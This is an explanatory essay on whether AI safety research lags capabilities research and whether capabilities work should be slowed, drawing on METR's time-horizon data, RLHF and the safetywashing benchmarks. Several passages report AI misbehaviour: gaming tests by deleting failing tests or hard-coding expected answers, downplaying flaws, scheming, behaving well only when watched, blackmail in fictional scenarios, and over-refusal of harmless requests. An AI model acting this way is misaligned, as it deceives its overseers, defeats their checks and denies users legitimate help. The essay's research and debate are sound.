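# Is AI safety research harder than capabilities research, and should capabilities work be slowed?

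## Safety research, capabilities research and the race between them

Whether society should slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) depends in part on how two kinds of research compare. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Examples include training a larger model on more text so that it writes better code, and rewriting a chatbot's software so that each answer uses half the electricity. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A researcher might train a customer-service assistant to admit that it does not know the refund policy, even if an invented answer would please the customer more. Another might find out why a coding assistant deletes a failing test that it was told to make pass, and then change the training so that the assistant repairs the code instead.

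Safety research covers alignment research as well as work on evaluating, monitoring, understanding and securing AI systems. For example, safety researchers might test before release whether a model could help a novice break into a hospital's network, or write a program that watches an AI agent (a model that operates a computer on its own) and stops it before it wipes a disk. Neither task changes how the model itself behaves, so neither counts as alignment research.

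### Two amounts of work

In the simple picture behind this debate, more work is needed both to build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and to make AI that powerful safe. The danger is that developers will build it before the safety work is finished.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that creating a beneficial superintelligence, an AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, requires solving both how to build it and how to align it, while creating an unaligned one requires solving only the first problem. In a race between organisations, a careless competitor therefore has less to do and may well finish first. As a historical parallel, the paper notes that physicists built the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, but controlled fusion still does not supply electricity.

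The parallel is weak because nuclear fission was developed in the reverse order. Enrico Fermi's group ran a controlled reactor in Chicago in 1942, and the first atomic bomb came in 1945. The logic also proves less than it seems to. If safe AI needs two solutions and unsafe AI needs one, safe AI cannot come earlier, but the two could become possible at the same time. Safe AI comes later only if the alignment problem is still unsolved when someone solves the capabilities problem.

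A little arithmetic makes this precise. Suppose P units of work remain before powerful AI and researchers get through p units a year, while S units of safety work remain and researchers get through s units a year. Powerful AI arrives in P/p years, the means of making it safe in S/s years, and the dangerous gap is

S/s − P/p.

Suppose powerful AI requires 10 more units of research (P = 10) and capabilities researchers complete 2 a year (p = 2), while making it safe requires 8 (S = 8) and safety researchers complete 1 a year (s = 1). Powerful AI is then five years away and safety eight, a gap of three years. Safety researchers could close the gap by working 60% faster (s = 1.6), capabilities researchers could close it by slowing to 1.25 units a year, or both groups could change pace by smaller amounts. If capabilities research instead doubled its pace, powerful AI would be two and a half years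 away, and safety research would have to go 3.2 times as fast as it does now to be finished by then.

Nobody knows the real values of the four quantities, and there is no agreed unit for measuring them. The quantities may also depend on each other. If researchers can study some dangers only in systems that already exist, then slowing p also slows s, and a slowdown helps less than the formula predicts.

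The 2022 paper also considers a version with no fixed point at which AI becomes safe, where the probability of catastrophe falls gradually with time. Its guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a loss of comparable permanence), and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay therefore reduces total risk if it adds less than about one point of risk from other causes. Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, the paper puts the risk from natural catastrophes at 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 points a year, and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001 points a year. Both are far smaller than the reduction in AI risk from a year's delay.

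The risks from other new technologies are a stronger argument against delay, because an aligned superintelligence might help humanity survive them. Ord estimated the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the century, or roughly 0.03 percentage points a year. Delay still reduces total risk if a year of alignment research removes a full percentage point, but increases it if the research removes only a hundredth of a point. The paper describes its one-point estimate as very uncertain, but the argument only requires it to be right to within an order of magnitude. A reader who thinks alignment research is making almost no headway, or that the danger was never near 50%, can reach the opposite conclusion by the same calculation.

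### The argument for slowing

Laid out as premises, the case for slowing capabilities research runs:

1. Making powerful AI safe is harder than making it powerful.
2. Alignment research is at an earlier stage than capabilities research.
3. Extra people cannot fully replace years, because some of the work is serial: each step has to wait for the result of the one before. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, argued in 2013 that safety work suffers from this more than capabilities work does.)
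4. Automation will not close the gap by itself. AI systems that do research will speed up capabilities work too, perhaps more.
5. Slowing capabilities research buys time that safety researchers can use.
6. Slowing is feasible, and worth what it costs in delayed benefits and lost ground to rivals.

From these it follows that capabilities research should slow down until safety research catches up.

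The argument depends on some premises more than others. A late start can produce a gap even if the two problems are equally hard, so showing that alignment is no harder than capabilities weakens the argument but does not refute it. The claims about staffing and automation matter because they rule out the two obvious remedies, hiring more people and automating the work. Someone can accept all of this and still oppose slowing capabilities work because they think researchers would waste the extra years or that no government could enforce a slowdown.

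Yudkowsky, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which he co-founded) and campaign groups such as PauseAI broadly accept the argument and want a pause, meaning a halt to the development of AI systems above some level of capability. The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reject it because they think the danger is overblown and delay is itself harmful. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts part of it. In his 2026 essays, he calls for pacing, which means limiting how fast the most advanced systems improve without stopping their development.

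### How fast capabilities are moving

One of the quantities in the picture has something like a public gauge. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a time horizon for each leading model: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

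chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. If β were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, not its speed, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being even on each one. METR's example is OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour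 task done a thousand times, because they could be shared among many people.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. By early 2026 the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, more than double that of a model released two and a half months before. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) warned, however, that the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were still long enough to tell the best models apart, and METR considered any measurement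 above 16 hours unreliable.

In November 2026 METR published results on a harder set of tasks, which take people far longer and are in some cases more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) puts the doubling time on METR's earlier chart at four months and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. In a year, the horizon grows a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months and eightfold if it doubles every four. The rise from 50 minutes to 12 hours in about a year is 14-fold, which is nearly four doublings, or one every three months or so. Given the margin of error on the 12 hours,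 the doubling time could be anywhere from about two months to four and a half. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and by March thought that much too conservative.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing looks more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in those human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were hardly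 easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains, so a straight line on METR's chart does not mean that the difficulty of the tasks AI can do has risen steadily.

Ordinary work is a harder test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google released on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam's extrapolation for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converts a general index of AI ability into hours, and part from internal requests that nobody could have fulfilled, but a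 gap this large is hard to explain away entirely.

Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train on them directly. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and none met the standard it expects of employees. METR's November tests included some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is safety research, so this failure is direct evidence about the race between safety and capabilities research. But the sample is small and covers only one kind of safety work, and there is no curve for safety research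 to compare with METR's.

### Recursive self-improvement

The arithmetic above held the pace of capabilities research fixed, but that pace may change because AI systems now do some of the research. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. If the first round takes twelve months and each round halves the time needed for the next, new generations arrive after 12, 18 and 21 months, and safety researchers who planned on one a year lose most of the time they expected to have. The loop can also die out. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits it into three steps: better models have to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to add to total research effort even when computing power for experiments is scarce, and the extra effort has to produce better models. Weakness in any step slows the whole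 loop. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

AI has started to speed up its own development, at least at one company. METR examined internal data at Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

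Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, reads the finding as a sign that the full loop of automated AI research may be less than a year away. Davidson also expects full automation sooner than before, but thinks a runaway acceleration after that point is far from inevitable, since a shortage of computing power could still limit progress. Full automation has not arrived yet. METR (2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

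### Differential technological development

Slowing capabilities research is one way to change the order in which safety and capabilities research are finished. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea "differential technological development" in a 2002 essay on existential risks and returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom argued that even if humanity eventually develops every technology it can, it can still influence the order, and that a vaccine is worth far more if it arrives before an engineered virus than after.

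*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* applies the idea to several fields. If governments delayed advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology together while funding AI safety and biosafety, people would not have to face the dangers of the other two technologies without AI's help. The paper acknowledges that this much coordination may not be achievable. It also argues that the delay should be limited, because alignment research will probably bring diminishing returns, and at some point another year of it will remove less risk than another year of waiting adds.

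In the terms used earlier, the aim is to raise s relative to p, and a funder can do that by paying for more safety research without slowing capabilities work. Many people who oppose any slowdown support this milder form of differential technological development. With or without a slowdown, someone has to decide which projects are protective and which are dangerous, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions better can be both.

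## Whether the two kinds of research can be separated

Training language models on human feedback is hard to classify as one kind of research or the other. Its early developers at OpenAI meant it as alignment research, but it made models both better behaved and more useful, and it is now a routine step in building commercial assistants. It is safety research if classified by intent, capabilities research if classified by typical use, and both if classified by effect.

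For the argument about slowing AI, a project's effect matters most, because the gap between safety and capabilities depends on how much of each problem gets solved, regardless of intent. But nobody can observe a project's effect before funding it, so in practice people judge by intent and by how similar work turned out.

### Training on human feedback

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text and often ignores instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings.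 Finally, they used those predictions as a reward and trained GPT-3 to produce answers that scored higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks such as summarising a text, models trained this way also made up information less often, 21% of the time against 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, though they were no less biased. They did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and they greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in. It is an example of a safety tax, the extra money, time or lost performance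 involved in building a system safely rather than in the quickest way. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, presents the kind of training Ouyang and colleagues used as the standard remedy both for models that do not follow instructions and for models that repeat the misinformation and abuse in their training data.

People disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends having worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. The aim was to get the basic method working so that researchers could move on to harder cases, such as answers that people cannot judge without help from AI. Christiano's "wild guess" is that this work, along with early language-model training, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI a few days closer. A commenter replied that ChatGPT had done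 as much for capabilities as $10 billion of investment, and that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that the free chat interface mattered more and that training on good sample dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF.

Christiano also thinks that if the original team had not adopted RLHF, another team at OpenAI would probably have adopted it or something equally good. That is a reasonable defence, but if others would soon have done the same work, the original team can claim little credit for the safety benefits either, beyond whatever came of having them early.

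### Interpretability, oversight and evaluations

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, partly in the hope of detecting deception. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it. That December another group published H3, a design for language models that can process longer texts, and named the Anthropic paper as an inspiration, as did the designers of a successor, Hyena. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post from 2023, cites this as proof that interpretability research can help capabilities work, but says neither design is likely to bring powerful AI much closer. One commenter knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that was used in the best models.

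Another commenter thought interpretability research was harmful on balance, because it had improved alignment as rarely as it had improved capabilities, and capabilities researchers are more numerous and so would make more use of any finding. This does not quite follow, because a single workable method of alignment could be very valuable, while one more way to make AI more capable adds little if there are already many.

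Some of this work is now used in training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to guide training by understanding what a model is learning. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 podcast episode, describes Goodfire's first demonstration. A detector checks the model's internal state for signs that it is inventing facts, and the detector's output is used as a reward in further training. A model that invents fewer facts is safer and also easier to sell. But the model could learn to fool the detector, which would make the product seem better while the detector stopped working as a safety tool. Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath accept that the method is immature and that developers probably should not use it on the most advanced models yet.

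Scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot fully check, is even harder to classify as safety or capabilities research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents the case for each. Nobody can supervise a superhuman system without some such method, but developers also need it to keep improving their models once human trainers can no longer tell good answers from bad. The term also increasingly covers work on making models better at mathematics. The same experiment can serve both aims, so a researcher's intent does not settle how to classify it. A more useful test is whether the experiment includes a model that is trying to mislead its supervisor, since someone who only wants better answers has less reason to study that.

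Evaluations do not change the model they measure, so they can affect capabilities only through how people use them. Ren and colleagues describe a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) as an implicit competition among developers. A government can use a test of how well models find software flaws as a warning, but a company can also treat a higher score as a target. Designers have little control over how their tests are used. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes unambiguous questions only to check ordinary question-answering, yet Google DeepMind has reported scores on them as safety results.

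### Keeping externalities small

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose measuring how much a piece of safety research advances AI capabilities as a side effect, instead of arguing about how to label the research. They call this side effect a capabilities externality. Suppose one method raises only a model's score on a safety test, while another raises both the safety score and general ability. The second may not reduce overall risk, because a more intelligent system can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to report both changes and to improve the balance between safety and capabilities. They add that the most cautious researchers should avoid advancing general capabilities at all.

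Hendrycks and Mazeika's clearest example of safety research that can be separated from capabilities research is anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike the training data. Researchers have improved it without much change in general accuracy. Training on human feedback is harder to separate, because users prefer smarter assistants and so training on their preferences partly makes the model smarter. For truthfulness, they recommend work on honesty and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) over work on accuracy.

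This accounting covers only effects on the model being tested. The induction-heads paper would have passed easily, even though the designers of H3 read it. Benchmarks also wouldn't measure the investment that followed ChatGPT. Christiano objects to the goal itself. He compares holding AI back by not making it better at what people want to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful.

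### What safety benchmarks measure

Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, put the tests on a common scale, and found the weighted sum of scores that best separated the models (the first principal component). They used this sum, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as each model's capabilities score. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on safety and their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

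For comparison, the general tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40% as low. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts (used in oversight experiments) | 88.8% |
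| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
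| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied tracked capability closely. A company can raise its score on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, which they call safetywashing. They want every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation to capabilities, and they advise safety researchers not to work on problems that larger models will solve anyway.

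Two measures of calibration can differ widely in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. The commonly used Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so comparing models by Brier score mostly means comparing their accuracy.

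The study is better evidence about benchmarks than about research. TruthfulQA scores track capability across models, but Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT, their name for GPT-3 after RLHF, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. They compared the same model before and after RLHF, so the gain did not come from a bigger model. Ren and colleagues know that researchers can hold the model fixed, but they think researchers soon stop following such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. The sample is also small. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation above 39% or below -39% about one time in twenty, so the figures for bias and jailbreaks are compatible with no relationship.

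Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) later replicated part of this finding in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. On tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the models' rankings correlated more strongly with capability than with rankings on other tests of the same property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. Refusal was an exception. Models that were good at declining harmful requests also tended to decline harmless ones, and this pattern was distinct from general ability. Part of the result reflects how little safety tests agree with each other. Whether an AI judge did the scoring predicted agreement between two tests better than whether they were meant to measure the same property.

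*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied models acting as agents. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 60% with success on customer-service tasks, but at only 8% with resistance to jailbreaks. In fictional scenarios, more knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between knowledge and safety in these scenarios was −44% among 21 models, but shrank to −16% when the researchers enlarged the group to 40. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests, −64% among seven models, disappeared among 18. Individual correlations like those in the table may therefore not hold for newer models. The broad pattern seems more reliable, since Desai and colleagues found it both in models released before October 2024 and in later ones.

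### The break-even ratio

None of this settles how large an externality is acceptable. In 2015 Gooen and Shovelain, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, derived a limit. (FAI is "friendly" AI, roughly what people now call aligned AI, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.) As before, let P be the units of capabilities work remaining and S the units of safety work remaining. A project that completes g units of capabilities work and f units of safety work leaves P − g and S − f. The balance improves if less safety work now remains for each remaining unit of capabilities work:

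(S − f)/(P − g) < S/P.

Multiplying out gives PS − Pf < PS − Sg, and therefore

g/f < P/S.

A project helps only if its ratio of capabilities progress to safety progress is below the ratio of capabilities work remaining to safety work remaining. If 200 units of capabilities work and 2,000 units of safety work remain, the limit is 0.1. In Gooen and Shovelain's example, a mathematics paper with a ratio of 0.09 is below the limit, and a simulation of a rat with a ratio of 0.17 is above it. If capabilities research then advances until only 20 units remain, while safety research makes no progress, the limit drops to 0.01 and the mathematics paper's ratio is nine times the limit.

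The rule is too strict for judging one project among many. Suppose everyone else completes 20 units of each kind of research a year, and at that pace powerful AI is 10 years away and the means of making it safe are 100 years away. A project that yields 12 units of safety and 2 of capabilities has a ratio (g/f) of 0.17, so it fails the rule. Yet it brings safety forward by 0.6 years and powerful AI by 0.1, which narrows the gap by half a year. When the pace of other research is fixed, a project narrows the gap if g/f is below p/s, the speed of capabilities research divided by the speed of safety research, which is 1 in this example.

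Closing the gap is much harder than narrowing it. Gooen and Shovelain's second model considers a safety organisation that adds f units of safety and g units of capabilities every year. Safety is finished first if S/(s + f) < P/(p + g), which rearranges to

f > (S/P)(p + g) − s.

With the same numbers, the organisation must produce more than 180 units of safety research a year, nine times everyone else's output, even if it adds nothing to capabilities. Each unit it adds to capabilities raises the requirement by 10. If the rest of the world halved its capabilities research, the requirement would fall from 180 to 80. When safety is this far behind, the pace of other people's capabilities research matters far more than the side effects of safety research.

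The model assumes that whichever total is reached first decides between catastrophe and success. In the discussion below the post, one of the two called this "the most controversial, and hopefully false" assumption. The model ignores whether someone else would have made the same discovery, so it cannot account for Christiano's defence of RLHF. It also assumes that research proceeds at a steady rate and that work inside the organisation does not affect the pace outside, though the research on induction heads did. And it treats all units as interchangeable, whereas Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that extra parallel work on safety cannot make up for lost years of serial work. Secrecy is easier to include, because only capabilities findings that reach whoever builds powerful AI count against a project, so keeping them private lowers its ratio.

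### Whether alignment needs capabilities first

Some people in the field reject the division between safety and capabilities research. They argue that the two advance together because alignment requires a system to align. Engineers cannot make a fusion reactor safe without knowing how it will work. Similarly, how a future AI will learn and generalise is already a question about capabilities.

The history of RLHF gives the view some support. In 2017 Christiano and a colleague tried the method on the language models of the day, and the prototype was not promising enough to scale up. The method later worked well on GPT-3, which was far more capable. Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to come from people who have systems much closer to being dangerous, because only those systems will show problems such as deception in a form researchers can study.

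A commenter on Gooen and Shovelain's post suggested that safety research might produce a general recipe for turning capable AI into aligned AI, in which case later capabilities advances would also benefit the aligned system. But the recipe might require more advanced capabilities than an unsafe system does, so the commenter concluded that researchers should develop those capabilities in secret.

Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require further advances in capabilities, and that many other people are already working on capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and use what they build. This is good advice for someone choosing a project but a weaker argument for slowing the whole field, because somebody has to build the systems that safety researchers are waiting for.

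How much a slowdown would delay safety research therefore depends on how much work remains to be done on existing models, and there seems to be plenty. In mid-2026, Wang and colleagues still found that standard safety tests gave conflicting results for models released in 2024 and 2025, and researchers don't need a new model to resolve those conflicts. A slowdown would postpone the dangers that appear only in stronger systems, but it would also postpone research on them unless companies gave safety researchers access to new models first.

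## Whether alignment research is harder

Saying that alignment research is harder than capabilities research can mean that it takes more work, that researchers get worse feedback on whether the work succeeded, or that mistakes are harder to recover from. A task can be hard in one of these ways and easy in the others. Packing a parachute, for example, takes only a few minutes, but a mistake can be fatal.

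### More work

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that a safe system has to do everything an unsafe one does and more. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography who has long written about AI safety, has argued much the same. Suppose 1,000 possible designs would be powerful enough for some purpose and 20 of those would also be safe. A careless developer can build the easiest of the 1,000, while a careful one has to build the easiest of the 20, which cannot be easier and is probably harder.

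This argument is sound, but it compares a safe system with an unsafe one, and the case for slowing AI depends on how alignment research compares with capabilities research. If capabilities take P units of work and safety takes S, a safe system takes P + S, which is more than P whether S is a tenth of P or ten times as large. For example, a car with brakes takes more work to design than one without, even though the brakes are a small part of the work.

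Customers also make some of these extra demands. They would not pay for an assistant that ignores instructions, so developers do part of the alignment work for commercial reasons, as they did with RLHF. Developers are most likely to neglect work on failures that customers would not notice, such as a model behaving well only when someone is checking.

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Yudkowsky predicted that safe AI would need more mathematics and insight, while developers of unsafe AI could "cobble together lots of pieces". He was largely right about capabilities, but current alignment methods are mostly engineering too. Either he overestimated how much theory alignment needs, or these methods will fail on stronger systems.

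### The safety tax

The safety tax is what is lost by meeting the extra demands. Ouyang and colleagues found a mild form of it when RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on some tests. In an introduction to the idea, markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its performance. *Alignment tax*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Christiano with distinguishing between getting developers to pay the tax, for instance through agreements between them, and doing research that reduces it.

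One way to measure the tax is as a ratio of years. The forum post *Understanding how hard alignment is may be the most important research direction right now* divides the time humanity would need to build aligned AGI, if it waited until it was more than 95% confident of safety, by the time it will take to build AGI as things stand. In the earlier example, powerful AI is five years away and safety eight, so the ratio is 8/5, or 1.6. If safety researchers worked twice as fast, they would finish in four years, before powerful AI arrived, and the ratio would fall to 1 even though the problem was no easier. The ratio therefore depends on both the difficulty of the problem and the effort spent on it, and a high value could simply be because few people are working on safety.

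The safety tax, meaning the investment in safety needed to avoid an existential catastrophe, may also change as AI grows stronger. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, expects it to be low at first, peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and then fall. Because the tax concerns only existential catastrophe, a system can do a good deal of harm while the tax is low. It would start low because systems about as good as people at research and strategy would find it hard to build an independent base of power. They would need huge amounts of computing power to run a rival AI laboratory in secret, and a company looking for AI systems quietly steering its work would have a good chance of catching them.

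Cotton-Barratt thinks there must be some way to build a strongly superintelligent mind that does useful and safe thinking by construction, with little need for supervision. Moderately superintelligent systems will probably have worked out much of the theory by the time strong superintelligence arrives. The middle period is the most dangerous because the systems are strong enough to do great harm while the theory is still incomplete. AI may also have automated only some fields of research by that period, and capabilities research may be ahead because its results are easier to score.

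Suppose a company is willing to spend up to 30% of its research budget on safety. If staying safe takes 5% for systems at the human level, 60% for systems somewhat above it and 10% for systems far beyond it, the company can afford safety at every stage except the middle one. Its average spending on safety could look generous and still be too little for that stage.

The predicted fall in the tax depends on AI becoming good at questions that nobody can test directly, such as whether a stronger system would do something people would come to regard as terrible. Cotton-Barratt expects strong systems to be good at them because the ability is useful for many tasks and researchers can select for it on practice questions with known answers. In the comments on the essay, Will Aldred gave only a 30 or 40% chance that even a superintelligence trying to do what people wanted would by default be competent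 enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophe. Dai has a related worry, and Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, discusses whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in programming, mathematics and science. If it does, the peak could last much longer than Cotton-Barratt expects.

### Worse feedback

Prediction loss gives capabilities researchers an unusually good way to measure progress. It measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability p to the word that came next, its loss on that word is −ln p, and researchers average this over many words. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of one half gives 0.69. Researchers can change the training method on a small model and soon see whether the loss fell. A low loss is also hard to fake, provided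 the text is new to the model.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) that alignment lacks tests as good as those for capabilities. Karnofsky wishes AI safety were like car safety, where crash tests give engineers a fairly good idea of what will happen on the road, and a missed fault usually leads to a few accidents and a recall. Most capabilities research works this way, and so does some safety research, such as testing for abusive language. But Karnofsky gives four reasons why tests for more dangerous behaviour could mislead.

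The "Lance Armstrong problem" is that a system may be good at hiding what it does. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while many competitors failed drug tests, but investigators established years later that he had doped throughout. If researchers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving people less often, the model may have become more honest, better at deception, or better at judging when it would be caught.

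The "King Lear problem" is that a system may behave well while people are in control but differently once they are not. Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom. Regulators caught Volkswagen, whose cars cut their emissions only during laboratory tests. Karnofsky suspects the regulators relied on road tests and on being able to understand the device responsible. The equivalent of a road test for an AI would give it a real chance to take power, which no one can do safely, and researchers understand little of what goes on inside an AI.

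The "lab mice problem" is that current systems may be too weak to show the behaviour that matters, so studying them may be like testing human medicine only on mice. The "first contact problem" is that methods that work on human-level AI may fail on AI far beyond that level, which nobody has any experience with.

The lab mice problem has shrunk the most of the four since 2022. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that leading models from several developers behaved in controlled tests in ways consistent with scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that AI systems now routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program or playing down problems with their work. Researchers therefore have real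 deception to study. But a model capable of deceiving people is also better at recognising a test, so progress on the lab mice problem has made the Lance Armstrong problem worse.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that AI safety is harder than aviation safety because there is less time and success is harder to measure. He expects progress to come from several layers of defence rather than one brilliant idea.

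### Measuring what a model is trying to please

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) bears directly on whether good test scores can be trusted. The study, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, examines reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader may be another model that scores answers in training, or a monitor that watches the model at work. In one example, a model asked for a random odd number noticed stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

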